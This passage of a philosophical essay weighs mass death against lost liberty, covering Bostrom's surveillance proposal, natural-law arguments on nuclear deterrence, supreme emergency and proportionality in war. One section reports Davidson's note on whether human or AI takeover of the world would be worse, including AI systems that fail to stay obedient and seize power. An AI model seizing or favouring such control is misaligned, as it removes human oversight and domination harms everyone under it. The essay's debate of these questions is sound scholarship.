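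Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, for beneficial technologies, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For example, he imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. If even a few people in every million wanted to destroy a city, that might be enough to make cities uninhabitable.

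Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from carrying out very harmful acts, no institution can reliably settle the most serious conflicts between states, and people have a wide range of motives, including a few people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

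Milder precautions would help only in some cases. Scientists can rediscover what others keep secret, and threats do not deter people who don't mind dying. Bostrom guesses that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction might reduce the risk from easily made weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent, because one such person would be enough for some weapons. He concludes that general protection would require both extremely effective policing and strong global governance. In his "High-tech Panopticon" illustration, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software checks the recordings for suspicious activity and alerts officers, who can send the police or a drone. Monitoring everyone in the world would cost about 140 dollars per person a year, which is less than 1 per cent of world output.

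Bostrom acknowledges that the people in charge of such a system could use it to stay in power forever. Surveillance could help despots prevent rebellion, and if people with a pernicious ideology captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress". Even if a government built the system only for emergencies and left it switched off, a later government could switch it on, which Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism". But he thinks waiting would also be dangerous, because once instructions for a cheap weapon were public, there might be only hours or days to act. He suggests requiring several independent parties to agree before anyone can use the system. A careful project begun in calm times might even reduce the risk of tyranny, if it kept people from starting a more dangerous project in a panic.

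Other critics doubt that the world needs such protection. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, and that we need not assume technology will keep developing. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* criticises Bostrom for offering a single remedy for every danger, though one reader replied that Bostrom discusses the drawbacks. Bostrom does not reach an overall verdict on whether the protection would be worth the risk of tyranny. If Caplan is right, Bostrom's proposed global governance is more dangerous than the cameras, because a world without independent countries would have no freer society for its rulers to envy.

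Refusing surveillance might not preserve liberty either. In the more optimistic version of Bostrom's story about easy bombs, governments respond to the destruction of cities with informers, police raids on private homes and executions on the spot. People would suffer both mass death and severe repression, much as Howard expected after a nuclear war.

Bostrom makes a limited comparison between mass death and the loss of liberty when he defines "devastation". He stipulates a threshold of 15 per cent of the world's population dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. He supports this threshold with the judgements that people who are very suspicious of surveillance would presumably accept much more of it to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions, and that people who value national sovereignty may reasonably prefer a world government to something as terrible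 as a nuclear holocaust.

The judgements are believable, but hard to reconcile with measuring disasters by humanity's potential. Fifteen per cent of 8 billion people is 1.2 billion, and humanity could recover from their deaths. By Huemer's count, they are only 0.0012 per cent of the lives still to come. If a permanent tyranny would halve the value of every future life, a 0.0024 per cent chance of it would be as bad, in expectation, as the certain deaths of 1.2 billion people. Someone who cared only about long-term potential would have to let those people die rather than build a surveillance system that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to permanent tyranny. Hardly anyone would accept this unless they already believed that only potential mattered. The calculation would change if the deaths also made extinction or permanent collapse more likely.

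### Takeover by people or by AI

Bostrom and Caplan were mainly concerned with human rulers. More recently, some researchers have asked whether it would be worse for people or AI systems to seize control of the world. Davidson (2025) compared the two in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he called a rough research note. An AI takeover would not necessarily kill everybody, so his comparison is partly between two kinds of permanent rule.

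Davidson starts with the character of the rulers. Evolution often rewarded human selfishness and cruelty, and people still gain from both during their lives. Developers try to reward AI systems only for good behaviour and can monitor them much more closely than a society can monitor its members. He thought the models of early 2025 already met human moral standards better than most people do.

But neither an average AI system nor an average person would seize power. Suppose, with invented figures, that we score rulers by how well they would use the future. Out of ten possible AI systems, eight score 90 and two score 10. Out of ten people, eight score 60 and two score 30. The AI systems have the better average, 74 against 54. However, if only those who score below 40 would seize power, an AI takeover would score 10 and a human takeover 30. Davidson thinks this kind of selection makes AI takeover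 look worse, because we know much less about the range of values future AI systems might have.

He then gives reasons to think the effect is smaller than it appears. Whether an AI system seizes power depends more on its willingness to cooperate and respect rules than on its long-term aims. Developers who fail to make a system obedient might still make it care about human welfare. Selection also applies to people, since someone who seizes control of the world is unusually likely to be callous and self-obsessed. Humans are more likely than AI systems to act out of sadism or revenge. They are also more likely to make catastrophic mistakes, although a human ruler could take an AI system's advice.

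Some of Davidson's points favour human rule. A dictator who was completely secure and enormously rich would have fewer reasons to mistreat people. Future AI systems may spend most of their training on automated tasks that reward efficiency and progress instead of kindness, and a system with those drives might fill the future with activity worthless by human standards. Davidson still leaned towards the view that AI takeover would be less bad.

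In a discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the website LessWrong, one commenter said that several people there had already considered the question and concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation. The commenter also complained that readers were treating the "might" in Davidson's title as "will".

Unlike Caplan with his remark about eternity, Davidson gives an argument for his ranking, but it concerns only what the rulers would want and how competently they would pursue it. He assumes that we should judge the result by human moral standards, and he doesn't say how much those standards require liberty. A kind AI system that no one could remove would be a kindly master on a global scale. By Pettit's definition, the people under it would be as dominated as the subjects of a cruel dictator, so anyone who cares mainly about non-domination has little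 reason to share Davidson's preference. Someone who cares mainly about survival would first want to know which takeover was more likely to kill everyone.

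## Deciding without a common measure

Suppose neither of two defence policies can be ranked above the other, because each has the lower expected loss under some reasonable weighting of mass death against subjugation. A government still has to adopt one. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez thought a government could often rule out a policy without comparing outcomes, by asking what the policy requires people to intend.

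### The ban on killing the innocent

They held that nobody may ever intend to kill innocent people, whatever the consequences of refusing. By "innocent" Grisez meant harmless, which includes everyone who takes no part in unjust violence, dishonest shopkeepers as well as small children. The ban covers killing as an end or as a means, but not deaths that an attacker foresees without intending, although the attack may be wrong for some other reason. Kenny thought that the traditional rules of just war would not forbid a country to intercept ballistic missiles or to use nuclear depth charges against submarines.

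The American deterrent falls under the ban because it involves a conditional intention to kill civilians. Grisez compares it to a terrorist who will blow up himself and others unless he gets what he wants. Grisez thinks the terrorist is already morally a murderer, even if he hopes that nobody will die. Aiming the missiles at military bases would make no difference if the threat still depended on civilian deaths. Some people suggested that a president could bluff. According to the New York Review of Books, Finnis and his colleagues answered that submarine crews must really intend to obey an order to fire, whatever the president has privately decided.

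Kavka points out in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* that an evil intention of this kind may prevent serious wrongs without harming anyone. That makes deterrence unlike most wrongdoing, but the ban concerns what people are willing to do, so it applies even if deterrence works perfectly.

Finnis (1990), in *Natural Law and Legal Reasoning*, tries to derive the ban on intentional killing from incommensurability. He argues that each person's life gives everyone a reason not to destroy it, and that only a better reason could justify acting against that one. Since the goods at stake have no common measure, no reason can be better, so only emotion could lead a person to choose to kill.

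The American law professor Henry Mather, in *Law-making and Incommensurability*, replies that the argument works just as well in reverse. If saving a country from subjugation is not a better reason than sparing the people of Moscow, then sparing them is not a better reason than saving the country. Mather thinks Finnis needs a further premise, for example that nobody may directly harm a basic good unless reason requires it. Finnis defends the asymmetry by arguing that nobody could obey a duty to promote every good at every opportunity, whereas everyone can always refrain from attacking one. But people could also obey a duty not to kill that had exceptions for extreme cases. Luban had criticised the argument earlier, and concluded that natural law requires a society to redistribute wealth to people in need as surely as it forbids intentional injury.

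Incommensurability therefore rules out justifying killing as the lesser evil, but it does not establish the ban. Grisez argues for the ban separately. He thinks that life is part of the good of a person, that anyone who chooses to kill closes their will to this good, and that a morally good will must stay open to it. *Finnis and Aquinas on the Good of Life* likewise presents respect for every basic good in every act as a rule in its own right, alongside the Golden Rule. Neither position depends on incommensurability. Both would forbid killing one innocent person to save a million others, even though only lives are at stake and nearly everyone could rank the outcomes.

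Consequentialists object that this argument focuses on the killer's will when it should focus on the victim, as McMahan explains in *War and Peace* (1991). The usual reply is that most people think terrorism is worse than a legitimate act of war that foreseeably kills civilians, and that the difference lies in the intention. This is good evidence that people care about intentions, but they may not think intentions settle every case. In *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality, and Realism/A Fighting Chance*, James Turner Johnson objects on historical grounds that Finnis and his colleagues confuse a principle that grew out of prudence with the absolute command not to kill the innocent.

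The book defending the ban accepts that the West might fall under Soviet power if it obeyed. A review in Crisis Magazine argued that the book still underestimated the harm, because the American deterrent also helped to prevent a Soviet nuclear attack on China. Disarmament might therefore bring about the kind of war its supporters feared. The reviewer had once asked a Catholic bishop who favoured disarmament whether this would change his mind, and got no answer. On the natural-law view it should not, because the attack would be a Soviet crime and not something the disarming country intended. The reviewer compares this to excusing Neville Chamberlain, whose failure to oppose Hitler in the 1930s made him partly responsible for what followed. The comparison is fair up to a point, but Chamberlain could have resisted Hitler without intending to kill any civilians.

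### Supreme emergency

The American political philosopher Michael Walzer accepted the ban in nearly all circumstances. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he argued that a country may override it in a "supreme emergency", when the danger is imminent and of an extraordinary kind, such as conquest by the Nazis. He thought Britain faced such an emergency for a time after the fall of France, when it had hardly any way to strike at Germany except by bombing cities. He thought the bombing was wrong once the Soviet Union and the United States were in the war and the danger had receded. Most of its victims died in that later period. He also held that the crews carried some guilt even for justified raids. The New York Review of Books calls this kind of position "intellectual suicide", because it means that people must do something even though it is wrong.

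The same review treats the exception as consequentialist and concludes that it fails if consequentialism is false. That does not follow, since someone could think that consequences decide what to do in emergencies but not in ordinary life. But the review is right that the exception involves comparing outcomes. McMahan describes it as permission to attack innocent people when the consequences of refraining would probably be considerably worse.

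Walzer described the decision as a wager of a "determinate crime" against an "immeasurable evil", and he did not claim to have a unit for comparing them. But anyone who wants to limit how many people Britain could kill to prevent a Nazi victory has to judge that the victory would be worse than the deaths of some number of people and not clearly worse than the deaths of some larger number. We could avoid the comparison by lifting the ban whenever a country faces enslavement or extermination, however many people it would have to kill to save itself, but then an emergency that allowed Britain to kill ten thousand German civilians would also allow it to kill ten million.

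That judgement is fairly easy in the case of Nazi Germany. The regime was murdering millions of people, so its victory would probably have been worse than the bombing for both life and liberty. The judgement is much harder when the choice is between the kind of Soviet rule that Poland lived under in the 1980s and the twenty million Soviet deaths that the United States threatened. If those outcomes are unranked, refusing to kill would not be worse than killing, and Walzer's exception would not apply. Incommensurability can therefore help keep the ban in force, but only for someone who already accepts the ban and allows exceptions when refusing to kill would be worse.

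Walzer himself was more lenient about deterrence. He thought nuclear weapons had made supreme emergency permanent, and that threatening an evil in order never to do it might be defensible because doing it would be so terrible. He was comparing a threat with a massacre, which is easier than comparing a massacre with subjugation. But the threat carries some risk of a massacre, and to decide how much risk is acceptable, we again need to know how bad the alternative is.

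### Fairness to the people at risk

Finnis's second principle for cases without a common measure is the Golden Rule, which in his version says that people must not impose on others what they would not want to be obliged to accept themselves. To apply it, they have to know which burdens they consider too great. Finnis thinks they cannot work this out by reason and have to consult their feelings about the goods and harms involved. These feelings are not an objective measure, but fairness requires people to use the same measure for others as for themselves.

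A community can also settle by decision a question that reason leaves open. Finnis's example is a speed limit. Driving faster than ten miles an hour kills people, and reason doesn't determine whether the convenience is worth the deaths. A community could keep everyone below that speed or allow more without making a mistake. But once it has allowed faster driving, a man who drives at sixty cannot complain that the driver who hit him was negligent merely for going faster than ten.

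The rule forbids double standards in deterrence. A government breaks it by calling Soviet missiles aimed at its cities an outrage and its own missiles a sensible precaution, but would satisfy it by accepting both kinds of missile as part of the same bargain. The superpowers might therefore treat each other fairly under this rule while each held the other's children hostage, so natural-law theorists need the ban on killing to condemn the arrangement.

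The Golden Rule also permits different things to different people. Hook was willing to risk nuclear war for the sake of freedom and Russell was not, so the rule might allow Hook to impose that risk on others but would forbid Russell to do so. Both men would be consistent, but whether the policy was fair to a family in Leningrad would depend on which man had made it.

One remedy is to ask the people who bear the risk. Most people endangered by traffic also use the roads, and they can vote for a lower speed limit. But a farmer in neutral Sweden had no vote on the American nuclear deterrent, though fallout could have reached her fields. Most of the world's people had no vote either, and many of their governments have since objected. In 2017, 122 countries voted at the United Nations for a treaty that bans using nuclear weapons or threatening to use them, but no nuclear-armed country took part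 in the negotiations.

Requiring everyone's consent would rule out every policy. Swedes might reject the deterrent, West Germans might reject disarmament, and the Chinese would have good reason to reject disarmament too if the reviewer in *Crisis* was right about Soviet intentions. A government also could not rely on people's own reports of how much they stood to lose. Mather makes this point about third parties harmed by market sales, who would probably overstate their losses if asked.

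The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon offers a less demanding test in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He asks whether anyone could reasonably reject the principles that permit a policy, given the burden other principles would place on someone else. This avoids adding up the losses of many people, but it still requires comparing the Swede's objection to a risk of death with the West German's objection to a risk of subjugation, which is impossible if life and liberty can't be compared.

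Fairness settles some narrower questions without needing an exchange rate between life and liberty. If a government could defend itself equally well with weapons that spread less fallout over its neighbours, it could not fairly refuse to switch just because the neighbours had no vote. It should also count a death abroad as no less serious than a death at home when deciding what risks to impose on outsiders.

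People who are not yet born cannot vote or refuse. Finnis includes them among the persons whose good nobody can weigh and balance. We can apply the Golden Rule to them by asking what we would have wanted from our own ancestors. Most people would be appalled to learn that some eighteenth-century ministers had run a one-in-ten risk of ending the human race to keep their country independent. Many are also grateful that earlier generations risked a great deal to resist tyranny. So this test gives a clearer answer against gambling with extinction than on how much war a generation may risk for its grandchildren's freedom. It is also hard to see what complaint someone born under a dictatorship could have about it if, as McMahan pointed out, they would never have existed without it.

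### Choosing for people who disagree

If prohibitions and fairness still leave several policies open, perhaps a government can simply choose. Raz argues in *Engaging Reason* (1999) that such choices are normal. In his view, reasons make some options eligible, and people then choose among these by an act of will, without needing a further reason for the one they pick. When Germany invaded Denmark and Norway in April 1940, Denmark surrendered within hours, while Norway fought for two months. Few people would say that either country acted against reason.

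Mather asks a little more of lawmakers. He calls their choice between incommensurable goods rational if they can give a reason for it that no other reason defeats, even if some reasonable people would reject that reason. They might appeal to a moral principle or to a national tradition, as Norwegians could have appealed to their country's recent and hard-won independence. He also permits choosing by intuition, though he would not call it rational in the same sense. He thinks an arbitrary choice would be irrational in most lawmaking.

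On Chang's view, a commitment creates a new reason only where existing reasons leave the choice open. A government may commit itself to retaliate, but once an attack comes, the deterrent threat has failed, and Grisez observes that there will then be nothing to gain by carrying it out. The reasons against killing millions of people are as strong as ever, so the earlier commitment cannot supply a reason to kill them. The decision to keep a deterrent in the first place is more open, since the deterrent might prevent both war and domination. But a government cannot settle that decision by commitment if the ban on killing the innocent already rules out the deterrent.

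A commitment to a defence policy also binds people who would have chosen differently. Finnis describes political authority as a technique for making social choices without unanimity. Defence needs such authority more than most areas of policy, because one policy has to cover everybody. If citizens who fear war and citizens who fear conquest can all vote and try to persuade each other, the losers have some reason to accept the result.

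People outvoted on such a choice have less reason to accept the result than they would after a vote on taxes. The losers in an election usually accept the result partly because they may win the next one, and they are unlikely to get that chance after nuclear war or conquest. A deeper difficulty follows from McMahan's argument that a state has no rights beyond those its members have as individuals. A woman may risk her own life for her freedom, but she has no right to risk her neighbour's, and it is hard to see how she and ten million others could gain that right by outvoting him.

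Taken strictly, this would forbid disarmament as well, since a majority that disarmed would be risking the minority's freedom for the sake of peace. Any defence policy exposes some citizens to a danger they would rather not face, so their disagreement alone cannot make a policy wrong. An elected government can at least tell these citizens that they had a fair share in a decision that someone had to make, but it can't say this to foreigners. A commitment by American voters might explain why Americans should accept a greater risk of war, but Poles or Swedes, who took no part in it, could reasonably ask what it has to do with them.

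### Proportion in war

The claim that life and liberty cannot be compared may be too strong, because it implies that no war for freedom could be disproportionate. Just-war theory, the traditional rules for when and how countries may fight, requires proportionality, meaning that the expected harm of a war or an attack must not outweigh the good. In *Deterrence and Deontology*, McMahan accepts this requirement as a rough guide, despite his doubts about comparing some people's lives with the liberty of others.

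About 900 people died in the Falklands War of 1982 before Britain recovered the islands from Argentina, and about 1,800 people lived there. People disagreed about whether recovering the islands justified those deaths, but almost everyone would have agreed that destroying Buenos Aires with a nuclear weapon to recover them would have been monstrous.

Natural-law theorists can explain that last judgement without comparing lives and liberty, because the attack would have involved intending to kill innocent people. They can also explain many other judgements of proportion. Grisez says that the real fault of a nation that keeps fighting after defeat is certain is a bad intention, since it can no longer hope to achieve any good by fighting, though it may seem to lack a proportionate reason. Similarly, a government that goes to war over something trivial to improve its position at home has no just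 cause.

For the remaining cases, Grisez appeals to the Golden Rule. Leaders should not impose on their people misery that they themselves would not be willing to endure as ordinary citizens. Nor should they do to an enemy's population, even as a side effect, what they would not want the enemy's leaders to do to theirs. The same rule can support George's claim that incommensurability does not make moral choices arbitrary. His example is a person who can either save a small child's life without any risk or play golf for another hour. Hardly any golfer would want a stranger to play on while the golfer's own child drowned, so it would be unfair to play on while someone else's child did.

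To see whether this is enough, suppose Britain could have recovered the islands only by bombing a naval base, and knew the attack would also kill 100,000 civilians in the surrounding city. The ban on intentional killing would not apply, because the deaths would be a side effect. British ministers would have to ask whether they would accept Argentina doing the same to Portsmouth for the sake of 1,800 Argentines. Nearly all of them would say no, so the rule leads to the right decision in this case.

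But a fanatical minister might sincerely say yes, because he cares so much about sovereignty that he would accept 100,000 deaths in Portsmouth, including his own family's, in exchange for a small territory. The Golden Rule would then allow him to order the attack. Most people would think he was wrong about what was at stake, not merely that his feelings were unusual. Finnis allows some criticism of such attitudes. Discussing speed limits, he says that human life is always a relevant reason and that a community should treat different dangers consistently. So we could criticise the minister as inconsistent if he also closed a bridge that was likely to kill ten people a year, but not if he were equally reckless about everything.

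Koons objects more generally to using feelings as a measure. He thinks feelings guide people well only because they are evidence of what is good for them, so if the options had no difference in value for feelings to track, feelings would give no reason to choose either one. Feelings can also conflict. A minister might feel drawn to fight now but expect to regret it later, and the theory has no rule for which feeling he should use.

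There is some evidence that natural-law theorists rely on proportion themselves. According to their critics Koons and O'Brien, Boyle and Grisez condemn certain abortions because the death they cause is out of proportion to the good they achieve, not because they are intentional killings. Boyle and Grisez could reply that "disproportionate" just means "unfair" here. But to call the harm unfair, they would have to say that nobody could fairly ask another person to bear it for so small a benefit, and it is difficult to explain "so small" without comparing the benefit with a life.

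Someone who holds the weaker view that only some losses of life and liberty are unranked can say that the fanatical minister is wrong, because 100,000 deaths are worse than foreign rule over 1,800 people. They might also say that the real war, with its 900 deaths, fell in the range where neither loss was worse, so proportionality neither ruled it out nor required it. The just-war tradition could accept such gaps. The review in *Crisis* likens a statesman applying the tradition's rules to a conductor interpreting a score, and two good conductors may interpret the same passage differently.
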